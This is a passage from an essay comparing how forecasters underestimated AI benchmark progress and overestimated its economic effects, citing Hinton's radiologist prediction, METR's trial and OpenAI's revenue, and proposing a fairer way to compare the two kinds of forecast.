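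But these results are not independent, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad. The three misses may therefore be little more evidence than one would be. The forecasters also were not too cautious about everything in AI, since progress was slower than they expected on altered images, where bigger language models were of little use.

### Capability and economic effects

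The table fits a popular view that people have underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how soon it will change the economy. So does a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI became very good at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists have other duties, and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more of them in 2025 than in 2016.

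It is too early to call this a general pattern. Most of the forecasts that were too low came from panels of people trying to win a tournament, while Amodei and Hinton were speaking in public about their own field, so the difference may come from who made the forecast. METR's trial is better evidence, because economists and AI researchers with no obvious interest in the result also expected far too much. However, the trial was small and its tools are now out of date.

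OpenAI's revenue is also an exception to the pattern, since it exceeded the company's forecast. This doesn't show that its customers became more productive, because firms can pay for tools long before they work out how to use them. The 2026 surveys show the same combination of widespread use and small reported effects. People who predicted rapid adoption and people who predicted little change in productivity could both claim to have been right.

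Economic forecasts are harder to score because they often lack a date or a measure. Altman expected disruption soon after GPT-4, but he did not say which businesses would fail or by when. A forecast of a mathematics score can be checked on the day of the test, but someone who predicted an economic transformation can always say it has been delayed. Even for household goods, Golder and Tellis's forecasts of when sales would take off, made a year ahead, were wrong by more than a year on average.

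For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask the same people, on the same day, when AI will pass a certain test and when a certain share of firms will report a certain gain from it. They could then measure both errors in years. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its newer panel about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, so the answers may eventually allow this comparison. The institute will need to include questions that come due at similar times, because a forecast for next year is usually easier than one for 2040, whatever the subject.
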